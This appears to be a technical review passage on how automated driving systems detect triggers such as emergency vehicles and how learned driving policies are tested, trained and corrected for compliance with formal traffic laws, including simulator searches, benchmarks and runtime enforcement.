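Feldman and colleagues began with a series of Tesla crashes, but they had no access to Tesla's detector, so their results don't establish what caused the crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, hit first responders' or road-maintenance vehicles on highways. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. Slowing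 by 10 mph takes just over two seconds of gentle braking. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes.

Collision warnings sounded in most cases, so the cars usually detected an obstacle eventually, but this doesn't show that they recognized an emergency scene. In 2021, NHTSA had asked Tesla about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which presents NHTSA's final findings, instead concludes that Tesla's system for keeping drivers attentive was too weak for what Autopilot let them do. In 211 of the 467 crashes NHTSA considered relevant, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen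 the warnings to inattentive drivers, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was enough.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm, if the trigger is rare. Assume again one 15-second encounter with a stopped emergency vehicle in ten hours of driving, so that the probability $p$ that a given 15-second stretch contains the trigger is 1/2,400. Suppose also that the detector raises an alarm in 99% of the stretches with a trigger ($r$) and 0.8% of those without one ($f$). The 99% is invented, and the 0.8% is borrowed from the school bus test, which also used 15-second drives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

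$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.99 \times \frac{1}{2400}}{0.99 \times \frac{1}{2400} + 0.008 \times \frac{2399}{2400}} \approx 0.049$$

The detector is right about more than 99% of the stretches, but 95% of its alarms are false. Over 100 hours, with ten real encounters, lower false-alarm rates would give these results:

| False-alarm rate per stretch | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
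|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 9.9 | 192 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 24 | 71% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 2.4 | 20% |

If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, the probability of a real trigger when both raised an alarm would be 86%. More images from the same camera would help much less, because a reflection that looks like a flashing light in one image will probably look like one in the next.

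### How probable the trigger must be

The car shouldn't necessarily ignore an alarm that is probably false. *BetterCheck*, a paper on vision-language models in cars, describes the two errors as very unequal: a car that detects road users who aren't there slows down unnecessarily, while one that misses real ones may make a disastrous decision. If $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of ignoring a real trigger and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of responding to a false one, responding has the lower expected cost when the probability of a real trigger exceeds

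$$\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The costs depend on the response. With invented ratios, the thresholds could be:

| Response | Cost of a miss, if a needless response costs 1 | Respond above |
|---|---|---|
| Ease off and keep checking | 99 | 1% |
| Slow by 10 mph and change lanes | 9 | 10% |
| Pull over and stop | 4 | 20% |
| Brake hard in fast traffic | 1 | 50% |

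An alarm with a 4.9% chance of being real justifies easing off but none of the other responses. The car would ease off needlessly about twice an hour, which passengers might tolerate, but pulling over that often for ambulances that aren't there would be useless and dangerous. If the first alarm comes early enough, better images as the car gets closer should raise or lower the probability in time for a stronger response.

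A monitor that reports violations needs a different threshold from a driving policy. Wrongly accusing a driver may be worse than missing one offense, so a 30% chance that a patrol car was there could justify slowing down but not issuing a ticket. The trace should therefore store the probability instead of only "true" or "false".

All of this requires a real probability, and a detector's confidence score may not be one. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a vision-language model's estimate of how likely a planned path is to be safe can be overconfident. Training data can also distort the scores if emergency vehicles appear in it more often than in real traffic. Suppose half the training images showed emergency vehicles and a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, was accurate for that mixture. In traffic where an emergency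 vehicle is present in one stretch out of 2,400, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 2,399, a probability of about 4%.

### Announcing the trigger by radio

Responders could instead tell nearby cars that the duty applies. In October 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) described a trial in which a stopped emergency vehicle broadcast its location, the length of road affected, the requested speed reduction and the safety margin for passing vehicles. An automated car received the message, left the adjacent lane, slowed down, and returned to its lane and normal speed after the incident. Changing lanes and slowing down would satisfy the state laws that require both.

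Independent evaluators found that the system met three of their four criteria. On the fourth, the car followed the speed limits correctly but needed to accelerate and brake more smoothly. The trial covered only one situation, and FHWA called for software with fewer bugs and more testing, including tests of more complicated incidents. FHWA published no figures for lost or incorrect messages.

A broadcast makes grounding easier because the car doesn't have to identify the protected vehicle's type or see its lights, and the message marks where the duty begins and ends. Unlike California's electronic messages to robotaxi companies, it goes straight to nearby cars. But it helps only if both vehicles have the equipment. Protected vehicles include tow trucks and, in many states, family cars with their hazard lights on. Until all of them can broadcast, a car that receives no message can't assume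 that the shoulder is empty. Cars would also need a way to reject forged messages.

The approaching-siren duty is harder to handle by radio because the emergency vehicle is moving. Loke (2017) points out in *Cooperative Automated Vehicles* that all the cars nearby may receive the same message, but each has to decide how to help open a path and detect when the emergency vehicle has passed. A car that loses the signal partway through can't tell from the radio alone whether the emergency vehicle has passed or is stuck behind a truck.

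## Testing a learned policy against formal traffic rules

A car that recognizes every siren may still fail to pull over. Engineers have four main ways to check whether a learned policy keeps such a rule:

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring recorded drives | How often the policy kept a rule in the traffic it met | What it would do in situations it never met |
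| Searching for violations in a simulator | That the policy can break a rule, with an example | That no violation exists, if the search finds none |
| Questioning the model about the law | Whether it picks the lawful answer | Whether it would drive that way |
| Proving a property of the policy | That a rule holds for every case in a mathematical model | Anything about cases the model leaves out |

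### Counting only the cases where a rule applied

Suppose a duty applied on $n$ of a policy's $N$ drives, and the policy kept it on $k$ of those. Compliance when triggered is $k/n$. The overall pass rate is

$$\frac{N - n + k}{N}$$

because it includes the vacuous passes. Here are invented results for 10,000 drives:

| Duty | Drives where it applied | Drives where the car kept it | Overall pass rate | Compliance when triggered |
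|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a red light | 8,000 | 7,960 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Stop at a stop sign | 5,000 | 4,950 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Pull over for a siren | 12 | 0 | 99.9% | 0% |

The car never pulled over for a siren, yet that duty has the highest pass rate of the three because cases where it didn't apply count as passes. Even with such cases excluded, pooling the three duties hides the failure, since the car complied in 12,910 of the 13,012 cases where a duty applied, or 99.2%. Engineers therefore have to report compliance separately for each duty.

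Tests also need enough encounters. Even if the car had pulled over all 12 times, its true failure rate could still be high, because a car that ignores 22% of sirens has about a 5% chance of pulling over 12 times in a row. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at the same 5% level takes 299 successes in a row. At one encounter every ten hours, that is nearly 3,000 hours of driving, and testing day and night or wet and dry roads separately would take longer.

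### A monitor for Chinese traffic law

In *No driver, No Regulation?*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) designed a monitor that runs on the car and checks a rule only when its trigger occurs. Each rule consists of a trigger, a judgment and, where needed, a threshold. For following distance, the trigger is that the car is on the main part of a highway with a vehicle ahead. The judgment compares the gap with a threshold of 100 meters at speeds above 100 km/h and 50 meters otherwise. Complicated rules reuse simpler ones. For example, the overtaking check calls the lane-change check twice, once for pulling out and once for moving back.

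An onboard monitor checks driving as it happens, so when a car starts to move left, the monitor can't determine from the motion alone whether the car is changing lanes or beginning to overtake. A program that checks a finished recording can use how the maneuver ended. The 2022 design resolves the ambiguity by reading the car's own decisions. The later version, which Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, evaluates only what the vehicle has done.

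Chinese law forbids a lane change that impedes vehicles in the other lane, but it doesn't say how much room to leave. The team looked for a threshold in recordings of human drivers, using two principles: there should be no crash, and the other driver shouldn't have to brake or steer noticeably. In 2022, this gave a minimum gap of 14 meters to the vehicle behind. In 2024, it gave a gap that depends on speed:

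$$d_{\min} = 13.6 - 3.4\,\Delta v$$

Here $\Delta v$ is how much faster the car is going than the vehicle behind, in meters per second, and the formula applies when $\Delta v$ is between −10.7 and 4. If the vehicle behind is going 5 m/s faster, the formula requires a gap of 30.6 meters, so a driver who pulls in 20 meters ahead would fail the test, though the 2022 threshold would have accepted the move. The law had not changed, and both thresholds came from the same set of highway recordings.

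The 2024 monitor counted violations only where a rule's trigger had occurred. It ran on recordings of Chinese highways and intersections, so these are results for human drivers:

| Rule | Cases where the monitor applied it | Share counted as violations |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, including minimum speeds | 18,953 | 95% |
| Following distance | 18,261 | 84% |
| Gap to the vehicle behind when changing lanes | 3,729 | 19% |
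| Running a red light | 12,994 | 4% |
| Giving way when turning left | 5,467 | 2% |

The 95% rate is mostly due to congestion. The rule sets a minimum of 100 km/h in some lanes, and the monitor has no exception for a driver stuck in slow traffic. Esterle and colleagues warned that a rate this close to 100% is a sign of a faulty formula.

The lane-change figure is also doubtful. In the sample that Yu and colleagues used to choose the threshold, the monitor wrongly flagged 24% of compliant lane changes. It later counted only 19% of all lane changes as violations, so many of those may have been lawful. The team had wanted to keep false alarms low because it designed the monitor for regulators.

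The red-light figure has a different weakness. Compliance when triggered is only meaningful if the trigger is limited to cases where the duty applies, but the monitor uses the same 12,994 cases for running a red light and running a yellow one. Those cases presumably include drivers who arrived on green. If so, the violation rate among drivers who faced a red light was higher than 4%.

The team also installed the monitor in an automated truck and staged three kinds of violation at a test site. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds, easily fast enough to run during driving. The test evaluated only the monitor, so it doesn't show how well any learned policy complies.

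### Searching a simulator for violations

A simulator can produce rare triggers on demand, so testers don't have to wait a long time for them to occur. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) present a program that searches for traffic situations in which a driving system breaks the law. They tested it on Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

An engineer first writes each law in signal temporal logic, using variables that describe the scene from the driver's seat, such as the color of the traffic light ahead. The same formula then works on any map. A law about yellow lights becomes two formulas:

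$$(\text{yellow} \land \text{at the stop line}) \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,2]}\,(v > 0.5)$$

$$(\text{yellow} \land \text{just before the stop line}) \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,3]}\,(v < 0.5)$$

A car that has reached the line must get moving within two time steps, and one that hasn't must stop within three. The law gives no time limits, so the researchers chose these. The search then has four steps:

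1. The program lists the different ways to break each law. A rule of the form $\mathcal{G}((a \lor b) \rightarrow c)$ has two, $\mathcal{F}(a \land \neg c)$ and $\mathcal{F}(b \land \neg c)$. For the yellow light, one violation is to hesitate on the line and another is to drive through when there was room to stop.
2. It runs 20 random scenarios and calculates, for each violation not yet found, how close each run came to it. This is the robustness of the violation formula. If the limit is 80 km/h, a run that peaked at 76 scores −4 for speeding, one that peaked at 79 scores −1, and one that reached 85 scores 5, which is a violation.
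3. It favors the scenarios with the highest scores and creates new ones from them by changing positions, speeds, weather or the time of day, and by exchanging settings between scenarios.
4. It repeats this for 20 generations, dropping each violation from the list once it has found an example.

Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws tested, and 173 of the scenarios ended in accidents. In one scenario, the car had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, then hesitated so long that it crossed on red. It also drove fast in heavy rain and fog, and misjudged its distance to a turning bus while overtaking. Some of these violations caused no collision, so testing only for crashes would have missed them.

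Guiding the search by robustness helped only a little. In runs of 420 scenarios, the search found an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 possible violations, depending on the road layout and Apollo version, compared with 15 to 24 for purely random scenarios. Many of the variables are either true or false, which probably limits how well a score can measure a near miss.

Sun and colleagues also gave Apollo the exact positions of surrounding objects, as Baidu recommended, because Apollo's perception software was still in development. The search therefore couldn't reveal failures to recognize a trigger. None of the tested laws concerned an ambulance coming from behind. The search found no violations of the laws about priority at junctions without traffic lights, but it may have missed some.

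Apollo is a modular system, with separate programs for tasks such as perception and planning. Version 5.0 made its driving decisions entirely with hand-written code, while version 6.0 used a deep learning model. Version 6.0 broke 14 laws and had 96 accidents, compared with 12 laws and 77 accidents for version 5.0. The researchers attribute the difference to the learned model, which drove more aggressively. That is plausible, but the two versions may also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about learning in general.

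Later projects have improved the search. *ROMAN* (2026) trained a scenario generator on 12,800 of LawBreaker's scenarios and gave more weight to riskier violations. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) used a language model to help encode the laws. Its search produced violations of all ten laws tested, in an average of 5.1 minutes each, while the best earlier method produced violations of nine. This test again used Apollo, as did *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which searched for traffic-light, stop-sign and speeding violations.

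An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns camera images into a planned path. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two of them, UniAD and VAD, in a simulator. Both did well in ordinary traffic and notably worse when surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially. The test measured safe driving, not compliance with formal traffic law. LawBreaker's method could in principle test compliance, because it needs only a record of what the car did. But the simulator would have to produce realistic camera images, because an end-to-end model can't take a list of object positions as input.

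Companies may also lack the tools. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found a similar search method promising, but many of their test scenarios were recordings they couldn't freely alter.

### Generating images in which a rule applies

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) test a network on artificial camera images that all contain a rule's trigger, so the network should never pass just because the rule didn't apply. They wrote seven requirements based on the Virginia driving code. One, from the law against following too closely, is that the network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front and in the same lane.

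This requirement is deliberately weaker than the law. Ten meters is less than any following distance the law would accept, and the network only has to avoid accelerating, even when the law might require it to brake. A network that breaks the requirement has therefore clearly broken the law, but it can meet the requirement and still follow too closely.

To create the tests, the researchers label simulator images with phrases such as "in the same lane", which a program derives from scene graphs. They then fine-tune an image generator on the images that meet a requirement's precondition. The generator produces 1,000 new images for each requirement, and a program checks the network's steering and acceleration on each one.

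The tested network always kept two of the seven requirements and kept two others 99.7% of the time. It passed fewer than 90% of the tests on the other three, but not all of those failures were its fault:

- One requirement was to slow down whenever a red or yellow light controls the lane. In the failures that the researchers examined, the light was red but a long way down the road. They suggest adding a distance to the requirement.
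- Another was to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 meters ahead. In all 30 failures that they checked, there was such a vehicle, so the network was right not to accelerate. After they retrained the generator on clearer examples, only one image in 1,000 produced a failure, and that image was also wrong.

Mozumder and colleagues report false-positive rates below 11.5%, calculated as a share of all tests, including the passes. A developer who receives a list of failures needs to know how many of them are real, which these rates don't show. For the green-light requirement, the rate was 11.3%, even though every failure they checked was a false alarm.

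None of the seven requirements involves an emergency vehicle. Adding one that does would require enough images of flashing lights to train the generator, and such images are scarce. A single image also can't show whether a car pulled over in time or stayed there until the ambulance had passed. Testing those parts of the siren duty would take generated video and a closed-loop simulator.

### Proving that a policy keeps a rule

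Mozumder and colleagues check a sample of images. A proof would have to establish the same thing for all of them:

$$\forall x:\ p(x) \rightarrow q(N(x))$$

For every image $x$ that meets the precondition $p$, the network's output $N(x)$ must satisfy the condition $q$. The output condition is easy to write, for example "acceleration is not above zero", but nobody can define the precondition in pixels. Xie and colleagues used a trained detector instead, but only for tiny images of traffic signs, while the driving network in *RBT4DNN* takes images of 900 by 256 pixels.

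Engineers can avoid reasoning about pixels by proving properties of a later part of the system. Manas and colleagues cite a 2024 project by König and colleagues that applied model checking to a behavior planner, the component that chooses maneuvers. Model checking examines every state that a formal model of a system can reach. It could show, for instance, that a planner always orders a stop after receiving the message "siren approaching", but not that the message arrives whenever there is a siren. An end-to-end model may have no such message to examine.

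### Questioning models about traffic law

A vision-language model can answer questions about a scene, so it is easy to test on rare duties. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of five countries. Each question comes with four frames from a simulated drive and four possible answers. The questions are divided into five levels of difficulty, and the hardest level covers conflicts like the one facing the car at the red light with an ambulance behind it.

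The team tested 14 models. GPT-5 pro had the highest score on single rules and on conflicts. Here it is beside Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model that the team also trained on the benchmark's own material:

| Level | GPT-5 pro | GPT-5 pro, scene described in text | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one rule | 86.9% | 89.2% | 72.5% | 90.3% |
| 2: several rules about fixed things, such as signs | 83.7% | 87.0% | 66.6% | 89.8% |
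| 3: several rules about other road users | 72.1% | 77.5% | 63.8% | 83.7% |
| 4: a mixture of both | 69.8% | 75.8% | 55.4% | 78.7% |
| 5: one rule requires what another forbids | 44.2% | 47.4% | 35.0% | 60.2% |

The trained model also reasoned step by step and could look up rules. Thirty human drivers answered 100 questions from each level and got more than 98% right. The weakest models scored about 25% on conflicts, which is what guessing would give.

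Replacing the images with a written description raised GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts by only three points, so its main difficulty was deciding which rule takes priority rather than seeing the scene. The correct answers depend on a ranking of the rules. The team cites Chinese traffic law for this ranking, even though the questions cover five countries. A model could lose points by applying a different but defensible ranking, although the human drivers evidently found the intended answers clear.

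All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher. Some questions are about yielding to emergency vehicles, but the main results are grouped by level and don't include a separate score for that duty.

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests whether models know that traffic rules differ between countries. Its 5,053 questions use real footage from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US, and the model has to work out the country from clues such as license plates and signs. Experts reviewed only a tenth of the near-final question set. For the rest, the team relied on a language model that had agreed with the experts 91% of the time, so some of the official answers may be wrong.

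Scores differed widely between countries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got 97% of the perception questions right for the US and 16% for Japan. When the researchers supplied the relevant rule, its score for Japan rose to 82%. The model could evidently detect features such as Japan's triangular stop sign but couldn't interpret them without the rule.

Supplying the rule works only if it is the right one. The models' accuracy dropped noticeably when they were given a rule that didn't match the scene, because they tended to apply it without checking. A car that looked up Virginia's move-over law while driving in Michigan might therefore change lanes without slowing down. The study covers only fairly small open models, so larger ones may detect mismatches better.

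### Knowing a rule and acting on it

A multiple-choice question prompts the model to make a decision, lists a few possible actions and leaves time to think. On the road, the policy has to detect an ambulance's siren without a prompt, find a place to stop, and control the steering and brakes until the ambulance has passed. Even a policy that has learned the rule can fail at any of these tasks.

A model may not need images of the road to score well. In the study by Ma, Xiao and Jiang, three models still answered 46% to 49% of the questions correctly without the images, and about 65% when they were given the rule but no images. The researchers think that the models often default to cautious answers such as slowing down or yielding. Those answers earn points on the test but don't show that the car would actually yield.

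Conversely, a policy trained only to imitate careful drivers might pull over correctly for every ambulance but be unable to answer any question about the law.

Engineers can test separately whether a model can identify the lawful action and whether it takes that action, by questioning it about a scene and then letting it drive through the same scene. For example, a hypothetical model might give the lawful answer in 90 of 100 scenes but drive lawfully in only 60. In at least 30 scenes, it would then have answered correctly but driven unlawfully. More training on the law probably wouldn't fix those failures, because the fault lies in how the model applies the law when it drives.

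Training a model on questions can affect its driving to some extent. After Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on DriveCombo, its planned paths were on average 2.68 meters from those of human drivers, down from 3.24 meters. But this was an open-loop comparison with recorded human driving, and a path can be closer to a human's without being more lawful. A direct test of lawfulness has to apply the rule to the action itself. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does this by checking a model's proposed actions against parts of the UK Highway Code written in logic.

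## Training and correcting a policy with formal rules

A program that scores a driving policy against a formal rule can also help improve it. Engineers can add the score to training so that the policy learns to comply, or they can leave the trained policy unchanged and correct its decisions while it drives (runtime enforcement). Training can teach a policy a maneuver it would never have proposed, such as pulling over, but doesn't guarantee that the policy will perform it. Runtime enforcement can block a forbidden action every time, provided the car has perceived the situation correctly, but it is often limited to the actions the policy proposes.

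### Rewarding a policy for keeping the Highway Code

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on three parts of the UK Highway Code, starting from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. The model receives a camera image, a navigation instruction and the car's speed and other readings as text. It outputs a throttle value between 0 and 1, a steering value between −1 and 1, and a written explanation.

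The model first learned by imitation from about 20,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator. The driver it imitated was an automated agent, not a person. Reinforcement learning followed, with these steps for each image:

1. The policy proposes four slightly different actions.
2. A simple model of the car's motion predicts where each action would lead a moment later.
3. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lists facts about the scene, such as a wet road or a pedestrian about to cross. A logic program uses these facts to decide which rules apply.
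4. Each rule scores −1 if the action violates it, 0 if the rule is inactive and +1 if the action satisfies it.
5. Training makes the actions with above-average rewards more likely.

The speed rule sets separate limits for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and applies the lowest. The following-distance rule multiplies a normal stopping distance by a factor for difficult conditions. The give-way rule requires the car to start slowing down in certain situations, such as when a pedestrian is crossing the road it is turning into.

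If $n$ rules are active and the action satisfies $n_{\text{pass}}$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r\ \text{active}} s_r \;+\; 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} \;-\; \lVert a - a^{*}\rVert^2$$

Here $s_r$ is the score for rule $r$, $a$ is the proposed action and $a^{*}$ is what the automated agent did. The last term is an imitation penalty. Inactive rules don't enter the average, so the policy gets no credit for duties that never arose.

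Suppose a car is turning into a side street that a pedestrian is crossing, with no vehicle ahead. The speed and give-way rules are active. The agent in the recording kept its throttle at 0.6, and any throttle of 0.2 or less counts as slowing down. (These numbers are invented.) All four proposals steer exactly as the agent did:

| Throttle | Speed rule | Give-way rule | Reward from rules | Imitation penalty | Total |
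|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1 | −1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | +1 | +1 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | +1 | +1 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In the top row, the rule scores average zero and the small bonus adds $0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.025$. The average total is about 0.43, so training makes throttles of 0.1 and 0.2 more likely, although the recorded driver used neither. The rule scores can therefore outweigh a bad demonstration. But if none of the four proposals had slowed the car, their rule scores would have been equal, and the imitation penalty would have moved the policy back toward a throttle of 0.6.

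Dagda and colleagues tested the policy on about 3,600 other images, selected so that each rule applied often enough to measure. They compared three versions of the reinforcement learning algorithm, and these are the results for the best one:

| | After imitation only | After rule-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Speed, average score | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Speed on icy roads, pass rate | 43.6% | 100% |
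| Following distance, average score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way, average score | −1.00 | 1.00 |

After imitation alone, the policy never slowed down when it had to give way. The overall pass rate doesn't reveal this failure because those situations were a small part of the test. After rule-guided training, the policy always slowed down when it had to give way, while the other two versions of the algorithm reached 0.88 on giving way. Following distance barely improved with any of the three versions. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the fact that keeping a distance requires continuous adjustment to other vehicles, whereas giving way requires a single change in behavior.

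### How much of the improvement came from the rules

Before the rule-guided training, the policy imitated the agent poorly, with an average throttle error of 47%. The error fell to 19% afterward. The reward in this second stage includes an imitation penalty, so it also trained the policy further to copy the agent. Dagda and colleagues didn't train a comparison policy with the imitation penalty but no rules, so better imitation may account for some of the gain in compliance.

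The researchers retrained the policy with one rule left out at a time. Leaving out the give-way rule raised give-way violations from 0% to 6.1%, and they conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behavior it describes. But leaving out the speed rule raised give-way violations to 5.4%, and leaving out the following-distance rule raised them to 4.4%, so all three rules apparently mattered about equally for giving way. The 6.1% is surprisingly low, given that the policy violated the give-way rule every time before the second stage. It may be a share of all test images, in which case it could represent nearly every situation where the car had to give way.

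The same evaluator supplied the rewards and the final scores. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to detect a pedestrian, the give-way rule was not applied, and neither the reward nor the score penalized a policy for driving straight on. The icy-road result may reflect a similar error. Dagda and colleagues describe recording in clear and rainy weather and don't mention ice, so the model may have misclassified some wet roads as icy. The policy would then have learned to slow down on roads the model classified as icy.

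The test was also offline, meaning the policy predicted its next five actions from recorded images and never drove the car. On straight roads, the best version predicted braking in 38.7% of cases and acceleration in 4%, compared with about 30% and 10% for the other two versions. All three rules can favor slowing down, and the reward has no term for completing the trip. A closed-loop test would show whether the extra braking holds up traffic.

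### Anticipating a violation

Dagda and colleagues' reward scores an action by its effect a moment later, but a violation can become unavoidable well before it happens. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that is passing a long truck when a no-overtaking sign comes into view. Their planner plans two seconds ahead, and when the sign is only two seconds away, the car may not have time to finish passing or drop back behind the truck.

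They therefore trained a critic, a network that estimates how much reward a car will collect from its present situation onward. The reward is a traffic rule's robustness, which is more detailed than a score of −1, 0 or +1 because a near miss earns more than a bad violation. A conventional planner generates collision-free paths that the car can physically follow, and ranks them higher if they lead to situations for which the critic estimates a high reward. Engineers can still inspect the planner's options and how it scores them, which is harder with a network that outputs steering directly.

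Huang and colleagues trained one critic for each of three German motorway rules, using 100 recorded traffic scenes into which they inserted no-overtaking signs. A planner using the critic began to rate the left lane as worse about 70 meters before the sign, compared with 50 meters for a planner that used only the rule's current margin. At 15 meters per second (34 mph), the extra 20 meters gives the car 1.3 more seconds to move over.

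Some of that advantage arises because the critic received the distance to signs up to 100 meters away, while the other planner detected them at 50 meters. The evidence is mainly maps of how the critic rates each part of the road, and it includes no count of violations prevented. The critic for the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left gave unstable estimates, probably because that rule depends on how several vehicles interact.

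### Permitting only lawful actions at sea

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) compares rewarding an agent for lawful behavior with preventing it from acting unlawfully. It uses the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which contain conditional duties much like those on the road. For example, when two ships are on crossing courses, one must give way and the other must keep its course and speed.

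A state diagram tracks which duty applies. In each state, a program works out which of about 50 combinations of acceleration and turning are lawful, and the agent can choose only among those. This technique, called action masking, applies during and after training. A ship that must give way has to turn at least 20 degrees, so that the other crew can tell what it is doing, and the turn must take the ships off a collision course. A ship that must keep its course has only one permitted action. If the other ship fails to give way and a collision becomes likely, an emergency controller takes over.

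Krasowski and Althoff proved that the diagram matches their formal rules and that the permitted actions comply with them. They then built 2,000 simulated encounters and trained three kinds of agent, ten of each. The agents with action masking always complied with the formalized rules and never collided. Agents without masking, including those rewarded for following the regulations, often broke the rules and collided even after training.

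This is good evidence that a reward may not be enough, but the reward was crude. It penalized the agent based on the other ship's distance, direction and speed, not on whether the agent had broken the formal rules. A reward like Dagda and colleagues' might have worked better.

The proof assumes exactly two motorized ships on the open sea and perfect measurements of the other ship. With three ships, the regulations can require one of them to hold its course for the second and turn away from the third, and they don't specify which duty takes priority. The regulations also require a ship in an emergency to minimize the risk of collision but don't define what that means, so Krasowski and Althoff could not verify the emergency maneuvers.

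Ships also have far more time to react than cars. The study allows 60 seconds to decide whether an encounter requires action and 40 seconds for each segment of a maneuver. A driver with an ambulance behind them has a few seconds and usually has to consider more than one other vehicle.

### Repairing the planned path

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) enforces traffic laws at runtime with a program added to the Apollo driving system, which checks each planned path before the car follows it. The program combines the path with Apollo's predictions for traffic lights and other road users, then calculates the robustness of the result for a set of Chinese traffic laws. If the robustness is below a chosen threshold $\theta$, the program finds the earliest moment responsible for the low value and changes the plan there.

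To decide what to change, it calculates how strongly the robustness depends on each quantity the car controls, such as its speed or position. This is the gradient $D$. The program picks the quantity with the largest gradient and changes it by

$$\delta = \frac{\theta - \rho}{D}$$

where $\rho$ is the current robustness. If this overshoots and makes the robustness worse, the program halves the change until it helps.

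In the researchers' example, a car is approaching a light that will turn red by second 8. At second 6, the plan puts the car 8.15 meters before the stop line, where the robustness is 6.15. With a threshold of 10 and a gradient of 0.5, the program moves the planned position back by $(10 - 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7$ meters, to 15.85 meters before the line.

The plan for second 8 doesn't change, however, and still puts the car 0.75 meters past the line. Apollo makes new plans continually, so the program gets further chances to correct it. Sun and colleagues prove that each repair increases a smoothed version of the robustness, which is much weaker than proving that the car will obey the law. They also assume accurate sensor data, and the program doesn't check that the car can drive smoothly through the altered points.

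They ran Apollo 7.0 through three junction scenarios in which it often broke the law on traffic lights, 100 times for each setting:

| Scenario | Apollo alone | With repairs, best threshold | With repairs, threshold of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40% | 99% | 81% |
| Single-direction junction | 18% | 96% | 24% |
| T-junction | 45% | 55% | 39% |

Apollo failed in the first two mostly by hesitating at green lights, so the repairs got it moving. At the double-lined junction, the average trip fell from 71 seconds to about 45. Results at the T-junction improved little because in heavy traffic Apollo often issued a stop command, which overrides the planned path.

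A high threshold makes the program intervene too readily. Many lawful paths have a robustness of about 1, so a threshold of 1 or more leads the program to change plans that were already lawful. At the T-junction, it changed about 8% of plans with a threshold of 0.9 and 52% with a threshold of 1. The extra computing time was negligible, averaging under 2.5 milliseconds per plan.

The program enforced seven of the 14 legal provisions tested. A provision counted as enforced if the car complied with it in more than half of the runs. Sun and colleagues blame the simulator for the failure to enforce the other seven, which include rules on overtaking, turn signals and fog lights. For example, the simulated car had no working fog lights, so the command to turn them on had no effect.

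### Limiting the final command

An end-to-end model may not have a separate planning stage that engineers can intercept. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that instead checks the model's final output, its command to the throttle, brake and steering. The guard has five rules that each set a limit on the command, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply at speed. If the command breaks any limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies them all.

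For a red light, the guard first works out the highest speed from which the car could still stop in the distance $d$ that remains:

$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2\,a_{\text{brake}}\,d}$$

With 20 meters left and braking at 4 meters per second squared, the car can stop in time from at most 12.6 meters per second. If it is doing 15, it is 2.4 too fast. The guard divides that excess by a scaling constant, say 5, and gets a limit of about −0.47 on a scale from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). A model command of 0.3 would become −0.47, and the steering would stay the same. If the network has low confidence in whether the light is red, the guard applies a milder limit.

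The team attached the guard to TransFuser v6, an existing driving model, without retraining it. They tested it in a simulator on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other unfamiliar ones.

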